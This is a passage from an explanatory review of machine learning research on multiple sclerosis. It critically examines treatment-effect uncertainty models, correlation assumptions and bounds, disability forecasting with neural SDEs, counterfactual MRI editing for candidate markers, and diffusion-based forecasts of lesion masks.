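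Their other laquinimod rule provides better evidence. It selected patients with a high probability of any benefit, P(ITE ≤ 0), and the researchers compared those on laquinimod with those on placebo. The gap between the two groups widened as the threshold rose, as it should if the model can find responders. The severity problem from 2022 remains, because a high threshold also favours patients with large predicted effects, who tend to have active disease. To isolate what uncertainty adds, the researchers would have needed to select the same number of patients by predicted effect alone and compare the two selections. Even so, finding responders to drugs with no significant average effect became a central claim of Durso-Finley's thesis, according to CVPR Daily.

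The rule also handles ties poorly. A patient who would develop no lesions on either option cannot benefit, but a normal distribution doesn't allow for exact ties. If the two predicted means are equal, the model assigns this patient a 50% chance of benefit.

The researchers did compare forecasts with and without uncertainty when they gave lesions a hypothetical cost of (lesions + 1)². Under this formula, one lesion costs 4 and ten cost 121, so the occasional very bad outcome carries a lot of weight. The following invented example shows how this can reverse a choice:

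| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the log count, μ | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Standard deviation, σ | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Expected lesions | 2.74 | 2.97 |
| Chance of fewer than two lesions | 55% | 43% |
| Chance of more than ten lesions | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Expected cost | 26.6 | 22.6 |

Drug A leads to fewer lesions on average, so someone who cares only about the expected number would choose it. It is also more likely to keep the patient below two lesions. Drug B has the lower expected cost because it makes a very high count less likely. With these numbers, the choice switches from A to B once the exponent in the cost formula exceeds about 1.43.

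Among the laquinimod patients, recommendations based on the whole distribution had a lower average cost than those based on μ alone. The advantage was largest when an intermediate share of patients were recommended the drug. The two policies were identical when they recommended it to everyone, and when they selected only a few patients, those patients had close to zero lesions anyway. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the variance improves a decision. The size of the gain depends on the cost formula, which treats ten lesions as thirty times as bad as one, and nobody has established that this ratio reflects the harm to a patient.

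### Choosing predictable patients for a trial

Uncertainty can also guide predictive enrichment. The group's earlier method selected patients with large predicted effects, whereas the 2023 paper selects patients whose outcomes are easier to predict. It measures how clearly a trial would detect a drug's effect by

z = average effect / √(variance on the drug + variance on placebo)

A treatment effect of a given size is easier to detect when outcomes vary less within each trial arm. To separate this from the influence of effect size, Durso-Finley and colleagues kept only patients predicted to have two to three lesions on placebo and one to two on treatment. They then removed the patients whose individual treatment effect (ITE) estimates were most uncertain, and the difference between treated and untreated patients became clearer.

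The formula leaves out sample size, so it does not show how much a sponsor would save. The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to the sum of the variances. If selection halved that sum by excluding half of the candidates, the trial could randomise half as many people but would have to screen as many as before. That would still save money if treatment and follow-up cost much more than a scan, but the trial would not show how well the drug works in the less predictable patients it excluded.

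The two arms of a trial contain different people, so adding the variances is appropriate here however a patient's two potential outcomes are related. The independence assumption does matter when the model estimates the effect in one person.

### An assumption no trial can check

If a patient's outcomes on the drug and on placebo have correlation ρ, the variance of the ITE is

σ²_drug + σ²_placebo − 2ρ σ_drug σ_placebo

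The 2023 model sets ρ to zero. Consider a patient with a mean log count of 1.0 on a drug and 1.9 on placebo, and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8. The mean effect is −0.9. If the two outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, the probability of benefit depends on ρ as follows:

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the ITE | Probability of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.40 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
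| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.20 | above 0.999 |

A randomised trial would give the same results under all four rows, because each participant supplies only one of the two outcomes. A larger trial would give more precise estimates of the means and standard deviations, but no information about ρ.

One reason to expect a positive correlation is that an unrecorded tendency towards inflammation would probably raise a patient's lesion count on both the drug and placebo. *Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects* (Bodik, Huang and Yu, 2025) examined 30 crossover studies, in which each participant receives both treatments at different times. The estimated correlation was above 0.5 in 25 of them and above 0.33 in 29. These estimates assume that the earlier treatment has no lasting effect and that the timing doesn't matter, which would be hard to defend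 in MS. The relevant ρ for the Montreal model may also be smaller, because it is only the correlation that remains after accounting for the scan and clinical data.

If ρ is positive, the 2023 model overestimates the spread of the ITE, so its probabilities of benefit are too close to 50%. It therefore understates the chance of benefit for most patients on an effective drug, but overstates it for patients whom the drug is more likely to harm than help.

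Independence has another odd consequence once treatment begins. Suppose the patient in the example develops four lesions on the drug, more than the model expected. If ρ is zero, the model's placebo forecast stays at about six lesions. If ρ is 0.5, the method proposed in *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (Bodik, 2026) raises the forecast to about nine, because the result suggests that her disease is more active than it looked. A doctor deciding whether the drug had failed would want to consider the higher forecast.

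Makarov bounds also limit the probability of benefit, but without assuming how the two outcomes are correlated. They use only the separate outcome distributions. In the example, about 81% of similar patients would have fewer than 3.6 lesions on the drug, but only 32% would on placebo. At least 49% must therefore benefit, because they would fall below that level on the drug and above it on placebo. No other cut-off gives a higher minimum. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) states the general formula, which puts the probability of benefit in this example between 0.49 and almost exactly 1. The minimum is well below the 0.74 in the table because two outcomes can be related in ways that a joint normal distribution does not allow.

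Such wide bounds are common. In *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions* (2014), Makarov bounds put the median gain in birth weight when a pregnant woman stops smoking between 0 and 843 grams. Additional assumptions lowered the upper bound to 457 grams. *Partial Identification and Inference for Conditional Distributions of Treatment Effects* (2021) notes that bounds may be narrower within subgroups, and *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (2024) develops a machine learning method to estimate the bounds for people with given features.

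For a very effective drug, the bounds can be tight enough to use. If 99% of similar patients would have no new lesions on ocrelizumab and 90% would have at least one on placebo, at least 89% must benefit. For a weaker drug such as laquinimod, a tool could report results for several plausible values of the correlation ρ, as Bodik and colleagues advise. It could also base its recommendation on the expected cost of each drug or the chance of fewer than two lesions, since neither depends on ρ.

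### From lesion counts to disability over time

The 2024 model forecasts EDSS scores up to 96 weeks ahead. It takes a 3D FLAIR scan and clinical data, including age, sex, EDSS, T2 lesion volume and scores for separate neurological functions. Two encoders condense these into a list of numbers, Z, that represents the patient's state. A neural stochastic differential equation then moves Z forward in time under a chosen treatment s:

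dZ = f(Z, s) dt + g(Z, s) ∘ dΩ

f is a network that sets the expected direction of change, dΩ is random noise, and g is a network that controls how strongly the noise affects each part of Z. (The circle denotes a convention for integrating the noise.) At each small step, the program adds the expected change and a random change to Z. Another network converts Z into an EDSS score at any chosen time. Durso-Finley and colleagues ran the model 30 times for each prediction, with different noise each time, to produce 30 possible trajectories. The forecast is less certain when these trajectories diverge more.

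To estimate a treatment effect, the method subtracts the placebo trajectory from the drug trajectory in each run, averages the difference over time, and takes the mean and variance across runs. The variance depends on how correlated the two trajectories are. They tend to rise and fall together if they share the same noise within a run, but are independent if they use separate noise. The data cannot show which is closer to the truth.

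The 2024 training also gives less reason to trust the size of the spread. The 2023 likelihood directly favored a variance that matched the prediction errors, but in 2024 the researchers used a form of squared error adapted for unevenly distributed scores. Under ordinary squared error, random variation between runs only increases the loss. The tests suggest that the spread still identifies the more reliable predictions. Among the 30% of natalizumab patients with the most confident predictions, the error was 18% of that for the whole arm.

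Over all treatments, the squared error was 0.575, compared with 0.662 for an LSTM, a standard network for sequences, and 0.674 for a network without a model of time. In EDSS points, the typical miss fell from about 0.81 with the LSTM to 0.76, a small gain on a scale that moves in half-point steps. The improvement was also uneven:

| Group | LSTM | 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| Laquinimod | 0.691 | 0.672 |
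| Dimethyl fumarate | 0.690 | 0.679 |
| Ocrelizumab | 0.616 | 0.555 |
| Placebo, relapsing MS | 0.696 | 0.655 |
| Natalizumab, secondary progressive MS | 0.857 | 0.533 |
| Placebo, secondary progressive MS | 0.675 | 0.358 |

When the results are weighted by arm size, about 60% of the gain over the LSTM comes from the secondary progressive trial, which supplied only 15% of the patients. A forecast that each patient's EDSS stays at baseline would be another useful comparison, since disability often changes little in two years.

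In the conference's published reviews, one reviewer recommended a weak rejection, arguing that the technique already existed, that two comparison models were too few, and that the paper did not explain how it handled differences between the trials' data. Durso-Finley and colleagues replied that the complete causal framework was new and that medical imaging had no other to compare it with. They added that another group had corrected the scans for uneven brightness and aligned them to a common template. These steps make the images more comparable but cannot remove differences between the trials' patients or in how doctors scored disability.

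The other reviewer recommended acceptance and suggested a prospective study and a comparison with a noise-free version of the model. The published comparison does not include that version, so it does not show whether the randomness improves accuracy or only supplies a measure of confidence. All three senior reviewers voted to accept, though one agreed that the methodological contribution was somewhat limited.

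The paper measures treatment response as uplift, the predicted EDSS change on the drug minus the predicted change on placebo, and neither reviewer questioned this measure. The third of patients with the greatest predicted benefit had more negative uplift than the third with the least, and the gap was wider among the most confident predictions. But the paper uses the same predictions to group patients and to measure their response, so even a model with completely wrong treatment effects could produce such a gap. The 2022 and 2023 lesion studies compared actual outcomes in treated and placebo patients, which is much stronger evidence. The same check is possible for disability, because the secondary progressive trial had a placebo arm and recorded every patient's EDSS.

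## What can generated images reveal about future disease?

Generated images can show which parts of a scan a network relies on when it forecasts new lesions. In MS, they have mainly recovered markers that neurologists already knew, and the Montreal group has not yet tested the new candidate markers. A more recent model generates images of where lesions might appear if a patient takes each drug, but so far the group has only shown examples of these treatment comparisons.

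### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

For a counterfactual outcome, the treatment models keep a patient's scan fixed and change the drug. A counterfactual image involves no change of treatment. Researchers start with a classifier f that forecasts a patient's future from a scan, and look for a slightly different scan x′ that reverses the forecast:

f(x) = active, f(x′) = inactive, with x′ as close to x as possible

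Only the treatment comparison concerns something a doctor could do, because editing a scan does not change the brain. People with many old lesions tend to develop more, so erasing lesions from the scan lowers the forecast for new ones. Even if someone could remove the lesions from the brain itself, the immune process that caused them would presumably continue.

### How the generator edits a scan

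Kumar and colleagues developed their method in 2022 on baseline FLAIR scans from 815 people with relapsing MS. They counted a patient as active if a scan one year later showed at least one new or enlarging T2 lesion or gadolinium-enhancing lesion. They first trained a classifier to forecast activity, then froze it while they trained the generator. The classifier's AUC on the test patients was 0.71.

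The generator receives the scan of an active patient and a target label. If the label is "active", it should reproduce the scan, and if the label is "inactive", it should alter it. Training minimises a weighted sum of four penalties:

loss = λ₁ × copying error + λ₂ × change to the scan + λ₃ × classifier error + λ₄ × lack of realism

The classifier error is high as long as the frozen classifier still predicts activity. For realism, a second network called a discriminator learns to distinguish generated scans from real scans of inactive patients, and the generator is penalised when the discriminator succeeds. The penalty on change is the squared difference between the original and edited scans at each voxel (a 3D pixel), which keeps the edited scan recognisable as the same brain. Subtracting the edited scan from the original gives a difference map, and the areas that changed most are the candidate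 markers.

The researchers edited only scans from active patients, because an inactive scan could be made active by adding a lesion almost anywhere, and because they saw little clinical use for markers of future inactivity.

Structural similarity between the original and edited scans, which is 1 for identical images, averaged 0.967 with the penalty on change and 0.642 without it. Plain copies scored 0.999, so copying errors explain little of the difference between the original and edited scans. The classifier's forecast flipped for every edited scan, with or without the penalty. A flipped forecast is therefore weak evidence that an edit is informative, because a generator can also flip the forecast by altering much of the brain.

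### The edits go too far

To see whether the edits made medical sense, Kumar and colleagues measured two known warning signs of future activity:

| | Real active patients | Edited to look inactive | Real inactive patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average T2 lesion volume | 13.40 | 2.27 | 7.20 |
| Share with Gad lesions | 33.87% | 0% | 3.43% |

Both changed in the expected direction, but by too much. Lesion volume differed by 6.2 units between real active and inactive patients, while the generator removed 11.1 units. The difference maps therefore show more than the smallest change that separates the two groups.

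The training penalties probably explain this. The classifier error keeps falling as the forecast becomes more confident, so training rewards the generator for further edits even after the forecast has flipped. Removing lesions barely affects overall similarity, because they fill only a small part of the brain. A scan with very few lesions also looks realistic, because many inactive patients have such scans. The discriminator scores scans one at a time, so a set of edited scans can pass even if their average lesion volume is too low.

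The group's later work shows how much the size of an edit depends on the settings. In *Imagining Alternatives*, Mohamed, Nichyporuk and colleagues (2025) trained 3D image generators on 7,107 FLAIR scans from ten MS trials and steered them with sentences such as "Subject has high lesion load". Raising the guidance strength from 0.5 to 2 increased the share of images with the requested lesion load from 70% to 99%, but reduced the similarity within each pair of images from 0.985 to 0.926. The images show invented patients, and the generators model neither treatment nor future outcomes.

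The lesion measurements in the 2022 study are approximate because they come from other networks. The network that outlined T2 lesions had a Dice score of 0.60 on test scans, where 1 means perfect overlap with the reference outlines. The Gad detector had an AUC of 0.79 and used FLAIR scans, although radiologists identify Gad lesions by contrast uptake on T1-weighted scans. The 0% in the table means only that this detector flagged none of the edited scans.

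### Known markers and new candidates

The generator reduced both lesion volume and Gad lesions without being given any information that either mattered. This is good evidence that the method can find real markers. The claim that it can discover new ones rests on difference maps from two patients. In one patient, the changes were spread across the white matter and the cortex, the brain's outer layer. In the other, they clustered around the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces at the centre of the brain. Some changes were in places where lesions appeared or grew over the following year, including tissue with no lesion at baseline.

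Separate evidence makes such early signs plausible. In *Abnormalities in normal-appearing white matter from which multiple sclerosis lesions arise* (2021), Elliott, Momayyezsiahkal and colleagues, including Arnold, traced 1,280 new lesions in 500 patients back through earlier scans. They compared each future lesion site with the matching spot on the other side of the brain and found that, averaged over many lesions, the T2 signal was already slightly higher at the future site up to two years before the lesion appeared. They left open whether such abnormalities could predict when and where a lesion will form.

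In the two example patients, the overlap could also be a coincidence. MS lesions often form around the ventricles, so edits there will sometimes match a future lesion by chance. A proper test would measure the overlap in many patients and compare it with the overlap from edits placed at random in common lesion sites.

Changes far from any future lesion are even harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues suggest that they could reflect a general tendency to form lesions, or the importance of particular brain regions. They could also be side effects of the editing. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested six generators meant to change the volume of one brain region and leave the others alone. They changed the chosen region reasonably well, but all of them altered other regions too.

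Kumar and colleagues describe their new markers as candidates that "can be the subject of dedicated validation studies", and acknowledge that no established ground truth exists to check them against. Each difference map is specific to one patient, so before validating a marker, researchers would need to define a feature that they can measure in anyone, such as the average signal in a certain region. They would also need to measure it in inactive patients, for whom the method produces no maps, because a feature that is equally common in people who develop no new lesions would be useless as a marker.

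### When the classifier uses a shortcut

A counterfactual image shows what the classifier uses, which may have nothing to do with the cause of the disease. The group demonstrated this on chest X-rays in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Kumar, Fathi and colleagues, 2023) by adding a black dot to most X-rays of people with pneumonia and to few X-rays of healthy people. A standard classifier learned to rely on the dot, and the counterfactual images changed the dot instead of the signs of pneumonia. A second dataset already contained a shortcut, because most patients with fluid around the lungs also had a medical device in the image.

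The researchers compared the standard classifier with a debiased one, trained to perform well in every subgroup, including sick patients without the dot or device:

| Measure | Dot, standard | Dot, debiased | Device, standard | Device, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity | 0.980 | 0.984 | 0.982 | 0.984 |
| Change in the classifier's prediction | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Reliance on the shortcut | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

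To measure reliance on the shortcut, they trained another network to detect the dot or device and recorded how much the detector's output changed after the edit. Similarity and prediction change were almost the same whether or not the classifier used the shortcut. The 2022 MS study used the same kinds of check to show that its images were faithful and flipped the forecast. The fall in lesion volume is more reassuring because it suggests that the MS classifier responds at least partly to the disease.

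One remedy is to steer the generator away from a known shortcut. *DeCoDEx* (Fathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) did this with a network that detects the dot or device, and reliance on the dot fell from 0.74 to 0.06. Adding the resulting images to a standard classifier's training data raised its accuracy on healthy people with a dot from 8% to 53%. With real devices, accuracy in the corresponding subgroups rose by only about one percentage point. The method also requires someone to suspect the shortcut and train a detector for it.

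Generated images sometimes reveal that a model has learned a shortcut nobody labelled. In *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging*, Kumar, Pertzov and colleagues (2025) used text instructions to remove an enlarged heart from X-rays, and the patient's pacemaker disappeared too, even though the training labels mentioned only "support devices". Pacemakers and enlarged hearts often occur together, but curing an enlarged heart would not remove a pacemaker. The researchers warn that edits may reflect such correlations instead of causes.

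None of these three studies used MS scans. In MS, a classifier might use differences between scanners as a shortcut. If one hospital recruited patients with unusually active disease, the classifier could learn to predict activity from the texture of that hospital's images. The generator would then alter the texture, leaving faint changes across the brain that could be mistaken for a diffuse sign of disease.

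### Prognostic, not yet predictive

The 2022 study describes its markers as predictive because they forecast future lesions. In trial language they are prognostic, and whether they also indicate who benefits from a drug is unknown. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers* explains that researchers generally cannot tell the two apart by studying only patients on one therapy. In this invented example, the treated patients look identical in both cases:

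| | Average lesions on the drug | On placebo, case A | On placebo, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the marker | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Without the marker | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In case A, the drug prevents two lesions in patients with the marker and two in those without it, so the marker is only prognostic. In case B, the drug prevents five lesions in patients with the marker and none in the rest, so the marker can help doctors decide who should take the drug.

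Kumar and colleagues cite the BRAVO trial for their data. Their classifier received the FLAIR scan but not the treatment, so "active" means active on whatever the patient was taking. Because BRAVO was randomised, researchers who had defined a marker could also use the trial for the missing test of whether that marker predicts a drug's effect. They would compare each drug with placebo in patients with and without the marker.

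Even a strong prognostic marker may be a poor guide to one person's outcome. *From MRI activity to treatment escalation in relapsing multiple sclerosis* (Buchka, Mansmann and Havla, 2026) gives the example of the Rio Score, a tool for patients on interferon. In the study behind the score, T2 lesion activity was associated with about eight times the odds of disability progression, but only 37% of the patients classed as high risk progressed.

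### Drawing future lesions for each drug

*Spatio-Temporal Conditional Diffusion Models for Forecasting Future Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Masks*, the August 2025 preprint by Gian Mario Favero and colleagues in Arbel's group, does include treatment. Its diffusion model generates a mask that marks the voxels where NE-T2 lesions are expected. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image step by step.

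The researchers trained the model in two stages on data from 2,131 patients in BRAVO, OPERA I and II, and DEFINE. The model first learned what lesion masks typically look like in each of the six trial arms. The researchers then froze it and added a ControlNet, a trainable copy of part of the network that feeds in the patient's own scans. Each run starts from different noise and produces a different possible mask. Combining many runs gives a heat map of where lesions are most likely.

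The main version uses both the baseline scan and the scan after one year to forecast new lesions in the second year. By then a patient has already spent a year on the drug, so the results do not show how well the model could guide a first choice of treatment. The table gives the results on test patients, with the share of active patients taken from the training data:

| Arm | Active in year two | AUC | Squared log error, average count | Squared log error, model |
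|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 58.1% | 0.826 | 1.775 | 1.538 |
| Laquinimod | 57.1% | 0.662 | 1.620 | 1.158 |
| Intramuscular interferon | 51.9% | 0.536 | 1.780 | 1.093 |
| Subcutaneous interferon | 33.7% | 0.705 | 0.991 | 0.842 |
| Dimethyl fumarate | 26.1% | 0.607 | 0.697 | 0.531 |
| Ocrelizumab | 1.5% | 0.868 | 0.010 | 0.006 |

The AUC here measures how well the model forecasts whether a patient will develop any new lesions. It was good on placebo and close to chance on intramuscular interferon. It was highest on ocrelizumab, but that value is the least reliable because it depends on very few patients with new lesions. The test set held about a tenth of the patients, which is somewhat under 60 on ocrelizumab, and if 1.5% of them developed new lesions, that would be only about one patient.

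Favero and colleagues compared the AUCs with a baseline that randomly labels patients active at the rate seen in their arm. This baseline cannot rank patients within an arm, so its AUC is always about 0.5. The baseline for lesion counts is also easy to beat because it predicts the arm's average count for everyone. A few patients with many lesions raise that average, so on a log scale the prediction is too high for most patients. In the 2022 lesion study, guessing the mean on placebo gave an error of 1.27, lower than the new model's 1.54. The test patients and the way of counting lesions differ, but the comparison provides no evidence that generating images of the lesions improves the forecast of their number.

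The masks did carry some information about location. The model predicted whether a patient would have a new lesion in the white matter with a balanced accuracy of 0.68, where chance is 0.50, and did about as well for the cortex. However, these regions are very large, and most new lesions form in the white matter, so predicting one there is not very different from predicting any new lesion.

For the treatment counterfactuals, the researchers retrained the model on baseline scans alone, because the one-year scan already reflects the drug the patient took and it would be wrong to keep that scan while changing only the drug's name. In the one patient they show, the predicted masks contain fewer lesions on more effective drugs. A model that did not use the patient's scan could produce the same pattern, since it learned that patients on ocrelizumab have far fewer lesions than patients on placebo.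 The researchers leave a quantitative analysis of treatment effects to future work. They could start with the uplift test from 2022, ranking patients by the predicted difference between two masks.

### Where will the next lesion form?

A harder test of location is to compare a model with an atlas of where lesions usually form, and none of the networks in FORESEE-MS reliably beat the atlas. Akhavan Aghdam and colleagues built the atlas by giving each point in the brain the share of training patients who developed a new lesion there, so it makes the same forecast for everyone, apart from adjustments for anatomy. Across all the brain voxels in 39 patients, the atlas had an AUC of 0.747, while the five networks scored between 0.643 and 0.682.

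Two of the networks did better when the researchers looked within each patient. They took the 20% of the brain that each method rated most at risk and measured how much of the new lesion tissue fell inside it. The averages were 67% and 66% for these two networks, compared with 57% for the atlas. But only 28 patients had new lesions, and just six of the 40 comparisons between a network and the atlas had confidence intervals that excluded zero. Four of those favoured a network and two favoured the atlas. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons.

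The networks' advantage may also come from lesions already visible at baseline, which the atlas ignores. Existing lesions can grow, and new ones may form nearby, so a network could score better by marking the area around them, without detecting any early change in normal-looking tissue. Excluding those areas would show whether the networks can detect such changes, but the dataset had no baseline lesion masks. The Montreal group has these masks for its 2,131 patients, and that many patients would also be enough to build a much better atlas than one based on about 31 people.
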